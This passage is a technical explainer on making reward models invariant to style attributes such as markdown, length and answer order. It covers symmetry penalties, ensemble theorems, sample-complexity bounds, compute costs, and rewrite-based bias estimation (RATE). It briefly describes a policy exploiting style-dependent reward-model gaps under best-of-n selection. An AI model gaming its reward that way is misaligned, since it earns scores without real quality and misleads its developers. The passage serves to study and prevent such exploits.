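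This term penalises only the asymmetric part of the weights, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises all of them. It adds $-\gamma Y$ to the equation for the departure, which outweighs any downward curvature if $\gamma$ is large enough. For any starting distance from the symmetric set, there is provably some $\gamma$ that makes the network approach the set exponentially fast. The proof again assumes gradient flow and the compatibility condition, and also needs limits on how sharply the loss can curve. In the one-weight model, the curvature at zero is about −0.68, so any $\gamma$ above 0.68 changes zero from a local maximum of the loss to a local minimum.

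In tests of the penalty on small digit classifiers, with random batches and random quarter turns, the augmented networks stayed close to the symmetric set at $\gamma=1$, while networks without augmentation drifted considerably. At $\gamma=10^{-4}$, the augmented networks drifted too. So combining augmentation with the penalty works better than the penalty alone, provided the penalty has the right strength.

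To compute this penalty, a developer must know which weights are symmetric. With that knowledge, the developer can also project the trained weights onto the symmetric set, which gives exact invariance immediately but may reduce accuracy. Nobody has a transformation of a language model's weights that corresponds to a change such as "make this answer more concise", so developers can't use either method for such changes.

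### Why an average can be invariant when its members are not

Suppose we train many copies of the one-weight model, each from a random starting value that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Half end at $u=2.4$ and half at $u=-2.4$. The copies with $u=2.4$ score the good answer 5.51 with markdown and 0.05 without, and the others do the reverse. Every copy has a large invariance gap, but the average score across copies is 2.78 both with and without markdown.

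The same argument works for larger networks. If the starting weights $A$ and $gA$ are equally likely, and augmented training acts on them in the same way, then every trained network has an equally likely counterpart that scores each input as the original network scores the transformed input. Averaging over all possible starting weights therefore gives an input and its transformed version the same score.

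Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved this first for infinitely wide networks trained with squared-error loss. In that limit, the average prediction after training for time $t$ has an explicit formula:

$$\bar f_t(x)=\Theta(x,\mathcal X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)\,\mathcal Y.$$

$\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal Y$ are the training inputs and labels, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the *neural tangent kernel* $\Theta$ measures how strongly training on one input changes the prediction for another. Because the training set already contains every transformed copy, transforming $x$ has the same effect on its kernel values with the training inputs as reordering the training set. If the labels are invariant, this reordering doesn't change the prediction. This holds from the first step of training and for every input, including those unlike the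 training data.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the need for infinite width. Its proof covers finite-width networks trained on random batches with randomly drawn transformations. It requires a symmetric distribution of starting weights, which a standard Gaussian initialisation can provide, and an architecture whose allowed weights remain allowed after a transformation.

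The exact result concerns an average over infinitely many networks. With a finite number, the average still varies somewhat when the input is transformed, and Gerken and Kessel's bound for wide networks requires four times as many networks to halve the tolerated error. They measured this variation by training networks to predict the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid is rotated by 90 degrees. On inputs far outside the training distribution, single networks' predictions varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while the averages of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

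For a reward model, the theorem guarantees much less than these numbers suggest. One fine-tuned model is a single member of an ensemble, and the theorem does not limit a single member's gap. Averaging the scores of several models doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions either if they all start from the same pretrained language model. The new scoring layer may be random, but the other starting weights are identical, and their mirror image is not an equally likely starting point. If the pretrained model favours the first answer in a prompt, every member may inherit that preference. Averaging across members will not cancel it, but averaging one model's output over both answer orders, as described earlier, will.

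### How large the remaining gap is

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, compared augmentation with an exact architecture on simulated systems in two and three dimensions. The networks had to predict the next state of a system whose behaviour is the same in every orientation. Wang measured each network's departure from equivariance by

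$$\Delta_{\text{eq}}=\max_g\frac{\lVert f(gx)-g f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert},$$

and also divided the prediction error at unfamiliar orientations by the error at familiar ones. The results cover five training runs for each setting.

| Training | Error ratio, 2D | Error ratio, 3D | $\Delta_{\text{eq}}$, 2D | $\Delta_{\text{eq}}$, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no augmentation | 67 | 951 | – | – |
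| Ordinary network, all rotations | 1.06 | 1.46 | $7.8\times10^{-2}$ | $5.1\times10^{-2}$ |
| Exact architecture | 1.00 | 1.00 | about $10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-7}$ |

Augmentation almost eliminated the loss of accuracy at unfamiliar orientations, at least in two dimensions. But rotating the input still changed the prediction by several per cent more than it should have, whereas the exact architecture's discrepancy was no larger than rounding error. Even with rotations of every kind and enough training examples to bring the ordinary network's average error below the exact architecture's, its $\Delta_{\text{eq}}$ stayed more than five orders of magnitude higher.

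The results were much worse when the augmentation covered only half of the two-dimensional rotations. Increasing the network's width from 64 to 1,024 units and the data sixteenfold raised the error ratio from about 30 to 49, because accuracy improved faster at the orientations covered in training. Even the most nearly equivariant network in this test had a $\Delta_{\text{eq}}$ of 0.34. Training on a strict subset of the transformations cannot guarantee exactness for the whole group.

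Wang also tested whether the remaining asymmetry matters when a planner optimises against the network's predictions. The planner used each network to choose actions that would turn an object to a target orientation. With the exact architecture, the final error was the same at familiar and unfamiliar orientations, a ratio of 1.000. The ratio was 1.401 for an ordinary network and 1.071 (confidence interval 1.008 to 1.119) for one trained on all rotations. Augmentation therefore removed most of the effect but left a small, measurable one.

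Wang ran these experiments alone on a laptop, under conditions that favour the exact architecture. Wang built most of the simulated systems from operations this architecture can represent, and they have exactly the symmetry it assumes. The exact networks were often less accurate than the ordinary ones at familiar orientations, so the experiments support a claim about the gap in accuracy between orientations, not accuracy in general.

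Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, learn some symmetries from augmentation far more easily than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to recognise three-dimensional shapes from sets of points, with a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. They measured how much a transformation changed the predicted class probabilities. The transformers learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few copies. On a standard dataset of everyday objects, combinations of these were harder to learn. Transformations that distort angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction, required many more copies and still changed the predictions more.

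The networks also remained approximately invariant to transformations larger than those in training, though less reliably for shifts than for changes of scale. To explain this, Santos-Escriche and colleagues examined *attention*, the step in a transformer that determines how much each point's representation depends on every other point. After training on shifted shapes, attention often concentrated on one landmark point, and the output of that step tended to oppose the original coordinates. One would expect this if the network were computing positions relative to the landmark, which a shift doesn't change.

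Such a mechanism can work without making the weights themselves symmetric. Attention depends on products $x_i^\top B\,x_j$ between points, where $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, no rotation can affect these products. But the attention pattern also survives a rotation $Q$ under the weaker condition

$$x_i^\top\,(QBQ^\top-B)\,(x_j-x_k)=0$$

for the points actually present. A network can therefore satisfy the condition closely on its training shapes and violate it on others. In a related task, where the output had to rotate with the shape, another learned matrix in the attention step did not have the form that exact symmetry for all inputs would require, although its outputs were nearly symmetric on the test shapes.

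### What carries over to reward models

None of these experiments used text, and all the networks were small compared with a language model. Their results don't show how large the gap in reward would be between a plain answer and its markdown version. Rotations also form a group of simple linear maps, unlike a language model's rewrites.

The theorems fit best where a text transformation is exact, as when a judge reads two answers in either order. Even there, they leave out most language models. Nordenfors and colleagues show that attention layers satisfy the compatibility condition when the transformation changes the features of each token (a word or part of a word) in the same way. Swapping two answers instead changes the positions of the tokens. Most chat models are *causal*, meaning that each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the second answer can draw on the first but not the reverse.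 The paper's example of a simple causal layer fails the condition when the two halves of the input change places:

$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\0&C\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}C&0\\B&A\end{pmatrix}\right]=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}A+C&B\\B&A+C\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average has $B$ in the lower left, where the causal layer must have zero. A real causal transformer is more complicated, but there is no reason to expect it to start or stay in a symmetric state.

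A small average gap does not imply exact invariance in reward models either, and this matters more for them than for image classifiers. A classifier usually receives inputs similar to its test set, whereas a policy trained against a reward model may find unusual responses whose scores still depend on style.

Augmentation constrains the model least on inputs unlike its training data. Gerken and Kessel trained networks on pictures of clothing in all quarter-turn rotations, then tested them on handwritten digits. About 20% of the quarter turns changed the predicted class for single networks, compared with about 5% for ensembles of 100. In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, ensembles of 1,000 networks trained on digits changed their prediction for about 1% of rotated digits and nearly 4% of rotated photographs.

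Selecting responses by reward makes rare gaps more common. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a style feature that the reward model overvalues by several points, and style has no effect on the other responses. The average gap is then a few thousandths of a point, which a test on ordinary preference pairs could easily miss. But with best-of-64 selection, about 6% of prompts will produce at least one such response, and it will often be selected. Tests of an augmented reward model should therefore include responses from the policy at several stages of training, as well as held-out preference pairs.

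Exact invariance would rule out this exploit on every input, but it wouldn't make the scores correct. Wang's exact networks had the same error at every orientation, and in one three-dimensional task that error was still 43% of the error from predicting no change. Similarly, an exactly invariant reward model could give a false answer the same high score with and without markdown.

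## What each approach costs in data and computation

Besides removing a bias, invariance can reduce the training data a model needs, because an exactly invariant model that scores one version of an input correctly also scores every other version correctly. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* illustrates this with a simple simulation that estimates 100 numbers from noisy measurements, given that the list is the same forwards and backwards. Only 50 of the numbers are independent, and each has two measurements, so averaging the data with its reversal halves the mean squared error.

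How much less training data the model needs depends on how much the symmetry restricts the functions it can learn. For style attributes in a reward model, the reduction can be close to zero. Augmentation requires extra computation before and during training, while averaging requires it every time the model scores an answer.

### How much data a symmetry can save

The most precise theorems are about *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts the value at a new point from a weighted sum of that point's similarities to the training points, with a penalty on complicated functions. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. Very wide neural networks can behave much like kernel methods, but a fine-tuned language model may not.

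Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, compared an ordinary kernel $K$ with its average over a group of permutations of the input's coordinates:

$$K_G(x,x')=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}K(gx,x').$$

With $n$ training examples, the averaged kernel has the same error bound as the ordinary kernel with $n/\nu_n$ examples. The factor $\nu_n$ is at most 1 and approaches $1/|G|$ as $n$ grows, so the benefit of averaging can approach that of having $|G|$ times as many examples, where $|G|$ is the size of the group. The proof assumes inputs uniformly distributed on a sphere of fixed dimension, noise with limited variance, and a true function that is exactly invariant and sufficiently smooth.

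The full gain from invariance may require a lot of data. Any function on the sphere is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the share of invariant waves falls to $1/|G|$ only at high frequencies. A regression needs many examples before it can fit those frequencies. In one experiment, Bietti and colleagues divided 12 coordinates into blocks and allowed cyclic shifts within each block. Blocks of two give 64 transformations and blocks of six give 36, yet the improvement took more examples to appear with blocks of two.

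Greatly increasing the effective data may improve accuracy only modestly. If all we know about the true function is that its slope is bounded, the error bound in $d$ dimensions shrinks only as $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. For $d=12$, multiplying the effective data by 64 cuts the bound by a little under half.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended the analysis from spheres to other compact curved spaces, and from finite groups to continuous ones. Apart from constants, the error is

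$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\operatorname{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $s$ is the number of derivatives the true function has. The space $M/G$ has one point for each orbit, and $d$ is its dimension. If $G$ is finite, the volume of $M/G$ is that of $M$ divided by $|G|$, so $n$ examples are as useful as $n|G|$ would be without the invariance.

A continuous group can also lower the dimension, which improves the exponent. If temperature on a globe depends only on latitude, invariance to rotations about the axis reduces the problem from two dimensions to one, and for $s=2$ the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case. They too assume that the true function is exactly invariant.

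In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) looked for the same gain in small neural networks. The networks classified points in a ring, and the points' labels stayed the same under $n$ equally spaced rotations, for $n$ up to 12. Adly measured how many examples each network needed to reach 80% accuracy. If the saving in examples is proportional to $n$, plotting it against $n$ on logarithmic axes gives a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.28, but the more conservative confidence interval ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more closely spaced dataset sizes gave −0.82. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out the predicted saving.

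Its clearest result is that imposing a wrong symmetry does harm, since networks that averaged over the same number of incorrectly spaced rotations needed more data than unconstrained networks.

Adly also found that an augmented network matched the invariant one exactly if it averaged its outputs over the rotations at test time, and fell short otherwise. This isn't a fair test of ordinary augmentation, because the augmented network also averaged its outputs during training, before computing the loss. Both networks therefore had the same training objective, and a match was to be expected.

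### Restricting the model or augmenting its data

Suppose we want to estimate the mean $\theta$ of a normal distribution with variance 1, and we know that the distribution is symmetric about zero, so $\theta$ must be 0. An estimator restricted to distributions with this symmetry gives the exact answer from a single observation, whereas the sample mean of $n$ observations has variance $1/n$.

This example from *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* shows that restriction can outperform ordinary fitting, but it doesn't show that restriction outperforms augmentation, since adding $-X$ to the data for every observation $X$ also makes the sample mean exactly zero.

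A small change to the example separates the two. Let the variance be $e^\theta$ instead of 1, so that distributions with a higher mean are also more spread out. The only symmetric member of the family is still the one with $\theta=0$, and the restricted estimator is still exact. Reflecting the data removes any error in the sample mean, but it doesn't change how far the observations lie from zero. If they happen to be unusually spread out, the augmented estimate comes out above zero. In large samples, the variances are:

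- about $0.67/n$ for ordinary fitting;
- about $0.22/n$ for augmentation;
- zero for restriction.

According to the paper, when only one parameter value is invariant, restriction recovers it exactly and augmentation usually doesn't. For larger sets of invariant parameters, the paper gives a condition that has to be checked case by case. It also notes that this kind of restriction is hard to apply to a typical deep network because nobody knows how to describe the network's set of invariant weights. Averaging outputs and canonicalization avoid this problem because they guarantee invariance for any weights.

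For more general models, Lyle compares upper bounds on test error, assuming symmetric data. The bound for averaging a model's outputs is no larger than the bound for augmentation, and the computable version of the augmentation bound is no smaller than the bound for ordinary training. But a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

The amount of training data can affect which approach is more accurate. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared two versions of a network that predicts molecular properties, one with built-in symmetry and one trained with augmentation. The error of the version with built-in symmetry fell faster as the training set grew, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce.

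### How many transformations augmentation needs

A group can be far too large for a developer to include every transformed copy. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, worked out how many randomly chosen transformations are enough. The answer depends on two numbers:

- $r$ is the dimension of the function class, meaning the number of independent coefficients that the model has to estimate.
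- $r_{\text{inv}}$ is the number that remain if the function must be invariant.

The main theorem concerns *projection estimators*, which fix a set of basis functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_r$ and estimate each coefficient by a simple average over the data:

$$\hat\beta_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\phi_j(x_i).$$

Each coefficient has a squared error of order $1/n$, so the total error is of order $r/n$. With full augmentation, only the invariant coefficients contribute, so the total falls to order $r_{\text{inv}}/n$.

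Now suppose that a developer draws a random set $S$ of transformations and applies all of them to every example. Because the estimator is linear in the data, this has the same effect as averaging the fitted function over $S$. The average leaves the invariant part alone. The rest has a mean of zero over the whole group, so averaging over $|S|$ independent draws divides its expected squared size by $|S|$. Apart from constants, the error becomes

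$$\frac{r_{\text{inv}}}{n}+\frac{r}{n|S|}.$$

How large $S$ has to be depends on the goal.

Reaching the best error rate takes about $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ transformations. At that point the two terms of the bound are equal, so further copies can at most halve it. The result doesn't depend on the size of the group, so it holds even for infinite groups.

Reusing one set $S$ across tasks requires about $(r/r_{\text{inv}})\log\min\{r,|G|\}$ elements. The error formula averages over random choices of $S$, so a particular choice could work badly for some functions. The extra logarithmic factor makes it very likely that a single set works for every function in the class.

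Exact invariance requires copies under every transformation in the group if the function class can represent every possible dependence on those transformations. For a less expressive class, a smaller set can be enough, especially if the copies can be weighted unequally.

These numbers can be far apart. Suppose that ten on/off switches generate a group of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ transformations. Let the function class have 500 invariant dimensions, plus one for each of the 1,023 other ways in which a function can depend on the switches. Then $r=1{,}523$ and $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ is about 3. With 100,000 examples, and leaving out constants, the errors are:

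| Goal | Transformations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | – | 0.0152 |
| Best error rate | 3 | 0.0101 |
| Reuse across tasks | 21 | 0.0057 |
| Exact invariance | 1,024 | 0.0050 |

The theorem assumes that the transformations leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, and it covers estimators much simpler than neural networks. The result also extends to yes-or-no classification, where the square root of the regression error bounds the extra mistakes.

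### Approximate averages are cheap for large groups

The same gap between approximate and exact invariance appears when a developer averages a finished model's output. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2025) defines *averaging complexity* as the smallest number of transformed versions that a weighted average needs to include, using the same weights for every input.

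The number needed for exact invariance is $|G|$ once the function class contains enough products of its basic features. A number of order $\log|G|/\varepsilon$ is enough to shrink the mean squared invariance gap to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

A text that lists ten options can present them in $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ orders. With the constants in the proof, about 400 random orders are enough to reduce the mean squared gap to a tenth. An exact average needs all 3.6 million orders if the class includes polynomials of degree 54 in ten inputs, but if the score is a weighted sum of the ten inputs, averaging over the ten cyclic shifts gives exact invariance.

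The logarithmic formula offers no advantage for small groups. With 32 transformations and the same target, it gives 92, so using all 32 takes less computation. A judge that compares two answers only needs to be run on the two possible orders.

The approximate guarantee is also an average over inputs, so large gaps can remain on unusual answers.

### A reward model with five style features

To apply these results to reward models, suppose a score depends on 1,000 content features and five style features, such as headings, bold type and bullet points. Each style feature is either on (+1) or off (−1), so switching any combination of them gives a group of $2^5=32$ transformations.

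If each style adds a fixed bonus or penalty, an ordinary model has $r=1{,}005$ coefficients. An invariant model has no style coefficients, so $r_{\text{inv}}=1{,}000$ and the ratio $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ is 1.005. Invariance therefore saves almost no data in this case, since an ordinary model with 100,500 examples would match an invariant one with 100,000.

The ratio is much larger if style changes how the model weighs the content. For example, a model might add more to the score for a correct calculation when the answer has headings. In the most flexible case, every content feature has a separate weight for each of the 32 style combinations.

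| How style affects the score | $r$ | $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ | Versions for exact invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five fixed bonuses | 1,005 | 1.005 | 2 |
| Each style changes the content weights | 6,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Pairs of styles also change them | 16,000 | 16 | 8 |
| Every combination has its own weights | 32,000 | 32 | 32 |

(These counts treat a constant term as one of the 1,000 content features.)

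The last column gives the number of versions that an equally weighted average needs. If each style adds a fixed bonus, the original and a version with all five styles switched are enough, because each style is on in one of the two. When pairs of styles matter, eight versions are enough, because they can include each setting of every pair equally often. A developer rarely knows which row describes a neural reward model, so only the full set of 32 versions is safe.

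Augmentation or an invariant architecture can correct a bias even when it barely reduces sampling noise and so saves almost no data. In the earlier markdown example, either one removes the 0.44-point bonus.

Invariance can also save data when there is no bias to correct, as with a judge trained on pairs in random order. If the judge learns a separate rule for each order, it has twice as many coefficients to estimate as one that ignores order, so invariance could halve the data it needs. The ratio $r/r_{\text{inv}}$ measures only this saving, not the separate benefit of correcting a bias.

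### What each approach costs to run

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs and wants to add one copy of each, with the style of both answers changed. Using a language model to write the copies takes 200,000 calls, and checking each rewrite for changes in meaning takes another 200,000. Rewriting every text twice, as Reber and colleagues did to offset rewriting errors, would double the number of rewrites. Each pass through the training data takes twice as long because the copies double its size. Once trained, the model needs only one scoring pass per answer, like any other reward model.

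Averaging moves the extra computation to the scoring stage. Best-of-64 selection on 10,000 prompts requires the reward model to score 640,000 answers. Averaging over two versions of each answer takes 1.28 million scoring passes, plus 640,000 rewrites if a language model produces the second version. Rewriting usually takes more computation than scoring, because a language model generates text one token at a time but can score a finished answer in a single pass.

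Canonicalization normalizes each answer once and scores it once. Deleting markdown symbols with a program adds almost no computation, but using a language model to rewrite every answer in a standard style would again take 640,000 calls.

| Approach | Before training | During training | For each answer scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation with $k$ copies | $2k$ rewrites per pair, plus checks | $1+k$ times as many pairs | One scoring pass |
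| Averaging over $m$ versions | Choosing the transformations | Up to $m$ times as many passes | $m$ scoring passes, plus any rewrites |
| Canonicalization | Writing and testing the normalizer | One normalization per answer | One normalization and one scoring pass |

A developer can avoid the extra training computation by training the model normally and averaging only its final scores. Training through the average can cancel out the computation saved by using fewer examples. In Adly's experiment, the invariant networks needed fewer examples, but each example took $n$ passes, so the total computation to reach the target accuracy stayed roughly the same.

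Canonicalization takes little computation but may save less data than averaging. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) finds that canonicalization's error bounds are at best equal to those of averaging and at worst equal to those of a model with no invariance. Averaging also gave better results in the paper's experiments, though it is infeasible for large groups. With the five style features, a program that could set every style to "off" would leave exactly the 1,000 content coefficients, so canonicalization would save as much data as averaging.

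Developers who choose augmentation can also choose between drawing new transformations throughout training and reusing a fixed set. *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) compares how many transformations each option needs to bring the gradient of the fully augmented loss below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Drawing new ones at every step takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$. A fixed random set takes on the order of $\log|G|/\varepsilon^2$, provided that the loss is smooth and its gradients meet certain regularity conditions. For the ten-option list with $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, drawing new transformations takes 10,000 and a fixed set takes about 1,500.

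The fixed set requires fewer transformations but more gradient calculations. Each step uses all 1,500 transformations, and the bound allows for about 100 steps, which makes 150,000 gradient calculations per training example, compared with 10,000 when each step uses one new transformation. A fixed set is therefore attractive when creating a transformed text takes much more computation than training on it. That is often true of language-model rewrites, which a developer can save and reuse in every pass through the data.

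If both methods need a language model to rewrite text, which one uses less computation depends on how many answers the reward model will score. In the example, augmentation uses 400,000 calls for rewriting and checking, while averaging uses one rewrite for each answer scored. If every call takes the same amount of computation, augmentation uses less after 400,000 answers, not counting the extra training and scoring passes. Canonicalization needs no language model calls for transformations that a simple program can carry out, such as deleting markdown.

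## What happens when the transformations are only approximate

A program can delete markdown, but shortening an answer or making it less flattering usually takes a language model. Such a rewrite can fall short of a true symmetry in three ways:

- **Side effects.** The rewrite changes other attributes too. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the length of a film review, the new version also lacked the original's HTML tags.
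- **Irreversibility.** Rewriting the text back does not restore the original, so the rewrites do not form a group.
- **A wrong target.** The attribute affects how good the answer really is, so even a perfect rewrite should change the score.

A better rewriter can reduce side effects and irreversibility, but it can't help if the invariance itself is wrong.

### What averaging loses

Suppose a rewriter $g$ switches an attribute to its opposite, making long answers short and short answers long. A developer averages the scores of each answer and its rewrite:

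$$s(y)=\tfrac12\,[\,r(y)+r(gy)\,],\qquad s(gy)=\tfrac12\,[\,r(gy)+r(g(gy))\,].$$

Both averages contain $r(gy)$, which cancels when we subtract them. The remaining invariance gap is

$$s(gy)-s(y)=\tfrac12\,[\,r(g(gy))-r(y)\,].$$

The gap vanishes whenever rewriting a text twice gives a text with the original score. A program that exchanges two demographic terms does this by restoring the original text, but the text doesn't have to be identical. If the second rewrite changes nothing, half of the original gap remains, as in the earlier example of stripping formatting.

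The cancellation also requires $g$ to return the same output each time it is applied to the same $y$. A language model that samples its words may produce two different versions of $gy$, so the developer has to save the rewrites or turn off sampling.

Reber and colleagues list reward scores for some originals, their rewrites, and the rewrites of those rewrites, so we can calculate the effect averaging would have had. The first row below uses the reward model FsfairX, and the other rows use ArmoRM, which has a much narrower scale.

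| Text and attribute | $r(y)$ | $r(gy)$ | $r(g(gy))$ | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review with typos, first letter | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Description of a degree, sentiment | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | −0.068 | 0.001 |
| Answer about fish soup, sentiment | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.002 | −0.025 |

In the film review, GPT-4o was supposed to change only whether the text began with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos. The second rewrite did not restore the typos, so half of the gap remains.

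To make the degree description negative, GPT-4o changed what the degree is "able" to do into what it is "unable" to do. Averaging almost removes the difference between the two versions' scores, but this is not a success because the versions make opposite claims.

The fish soup answer called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, although the dataset labeled the answer negative. The first rewrite called the soup a "wonderful example" and the second a "disappointing" one. Averaging makes this gap more than ten times as large.

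Reber and colleagues also give scores for eight randomly chosen explanations from ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers, with length as the attribute. Averaging would have cut the mean size of the gap from 0.019 to 0.009, though the gap would have grown in two of the eight.

A longer chain of rewrites can shrink the gap further. If the developer averages the original and its first $k-1$ successive rewrites, all the shared terms cancel and the gap is

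$$\frac1k\,[\,r(g^k y)-r(y)\,],$$

where $g^k$ means rewriting $k$ times. As long as the scores stay within a fixed range, this approaches zero as $k$ grows. However, errors can build up along the chain, and the score depends less and less on the answer that the policy actually wrote.

### A bad rewrite becomes a wrong label

In augmentation, a rewrite that changes the quality of an answer can make the training label wrong. Suppose that when only one of two answers contains a crucial step, people prefer that answer 80% of the time. A reward model that scores only this step should give the step $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ points.

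Now the developer adds a copy of every pair with the lengths reversed and the label unchanged. In a quarter of the copies, shortening deletes the step from one answer and lengthening adds it to the other. The answer with the step is then labeled "preferred" in 65% of the copies and 72.5% of the whole training set. The best score for the step drops to 0.97. If the step moved to the other answer in every copy, its score would drop to zero, and training would remove the useful feature along with the length bonus.

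Averaging a finished model's scores does not change its weights, so if the rewrite of a good answer loses the step, that answer gets half of the 1.39 points and other answers keep their scores. Training on a wrong label does change the weights, so it can affect answers that nobody rewrote. But a developer can check and filter the rewrites before training, whereas averaging needs a new rewrite for every answer the policy produces, including the strangest ones.

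Harmless-looking side effects of rewriting can also bias the reward model. If the rewriter gives every text a slightly formal tone and the developer rewrites only the rejected answers, the reward model learns to penalise that tone, just as it learned to penalise markdown in the earlier example of one-sided rewriting.

### Measuring a bias with two rewrites

The same cancellation is the basis of RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), the method with which Reber and colleagues measure how an attribute affects a reward model's scores. The aim is to estimate the average of

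$$r(y(1))-r(y(0)),$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of an answer with and without the attribute that agree in everything else. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset doesn't give this number, because the long answers may also be more helpful.

To see why one rewrite isn't enough, divide the features of an answer into three kinds. Let $w$ be the attribute itself, $z$ the features that rewriting preserves, such as the topic, and $\xi$ the features that it may alter by accident, such as grammar. Suppose the reward is a sum, $r=A(w,z)+B(\xi)$. For an answer with $w=1$, comparing the original with one rewrite gives

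$$\underbrace{A(1,z)-A(0,z)}_{\text{true effect}}+\underbrace{B(\xi)-B(\xi')}_{\text{side effects}}.$$

Here $\xi$ comes from whoever wrote the answer and $\xi'$ from the rewriter. If the rewriter usually improves the grammar, the second part is negative on average, and collecting more data doesn't remove it.

RATE rewrites the text again to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewritten versions. Their difference is

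$$A(1,z)-A(0,z)+B(\xi'')-B(\xi').$$

Both $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ now come from the rewriter. If they have the same distribution, their effects cancel on average. For the film review with typos, starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points when we use a single rewrite, but the two rewritten versions both score −5.6, so comparing them shows no effect.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ independent examples. Besides a bounded reward, the proof needs two assumptions:

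- The accidental changes add to the reward separately. The estimate can be wrong if, say, typos cost more in a long answer than in a short one.
- The accidental changes have the same distribution in both directions. If lengthening adds formatting worth 0.5 points and shortening adds formatting worth 0.2, the estimated effect of length is 0.3 too high.

The second assumption is doubtful for length, since a rewriter may invent examples when it lengthens a text and delete them when it shortens one. RATE would count the value of those examples as part of the effect of length.

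To test RATE on a case with a known answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on FsfairX's scores. As they corrupted more of the words, the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate both grew more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length on about 9,000 reviews. They varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%, with the opposite shares for negative reviews. As the correlation between length and sentiment grew, the simple comparison changed sharply. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, while RATE remained steady.

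A third test used 5,148 answers from the HelpSteer dataset to measure how much ArmoRM rewards helpfulness, an effect that should be positive. Making helpfulness more strongly correlated with complexity inflated the estimate from the simple comparison. Both rewrite-based estimates stayed nearly constant, and RATE's varied less.

The eight ELI5 explanations show that the correction can be large for a real reward model. With single rewrites, the longer version scored higher than the shorter one in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. When both versions were rewrites, the longer one scored higher in five of the eight cases, with an average lead of only 0.002. Eight texts are too few to establish ArmoRM's length bias, but in this sample most of the longer versions' apparent advantage came from something other than length.

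Reber and colleagues found a similar pattern in their full comparison of FsfairX, ArmoRM and a reward model from NCSOFT. Simple averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. NCSOFT had designed its model to correct biases in FsfairX, including length bias. Measured with RATE, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias comes from how people measured it. However, all three reward models are now old.

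### Screening a rewriter

RATE only measures bias, but its double rewrites can also help a developer choose a rewriter. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost Reber and colleagues about $60, so a test on a few thousand answers is affordable.

It is useful to compute $r(g(gy))-r(y)$ for each answer. Half the size of this difference is the gap that would remain after averaging, and a large difference suggests side effects or a change that the rewriter can't undo. Positive and negative differences can cancel across a dataset, so the developer should look at individual values as well as their mean.

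The typo experiment can also serve as a test. The developer makes an irrelevant flaw more common in answers with the attribute and checks whether the double-rewrite estimate changes. If it does, the rewriter's errors aren't cancelling out.

Neither test replaces reading the rewrites. The degree description would easily pass the first test, since its score returned almost exactly to the original value after a rewrite that reversed the meaning. Reading also reveals attributes that make no sense for some texts. When GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". GPT-4o also sometimes answered questions instead of rewriting them, until Reber and colleagues told it not to.

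### When length carries real information

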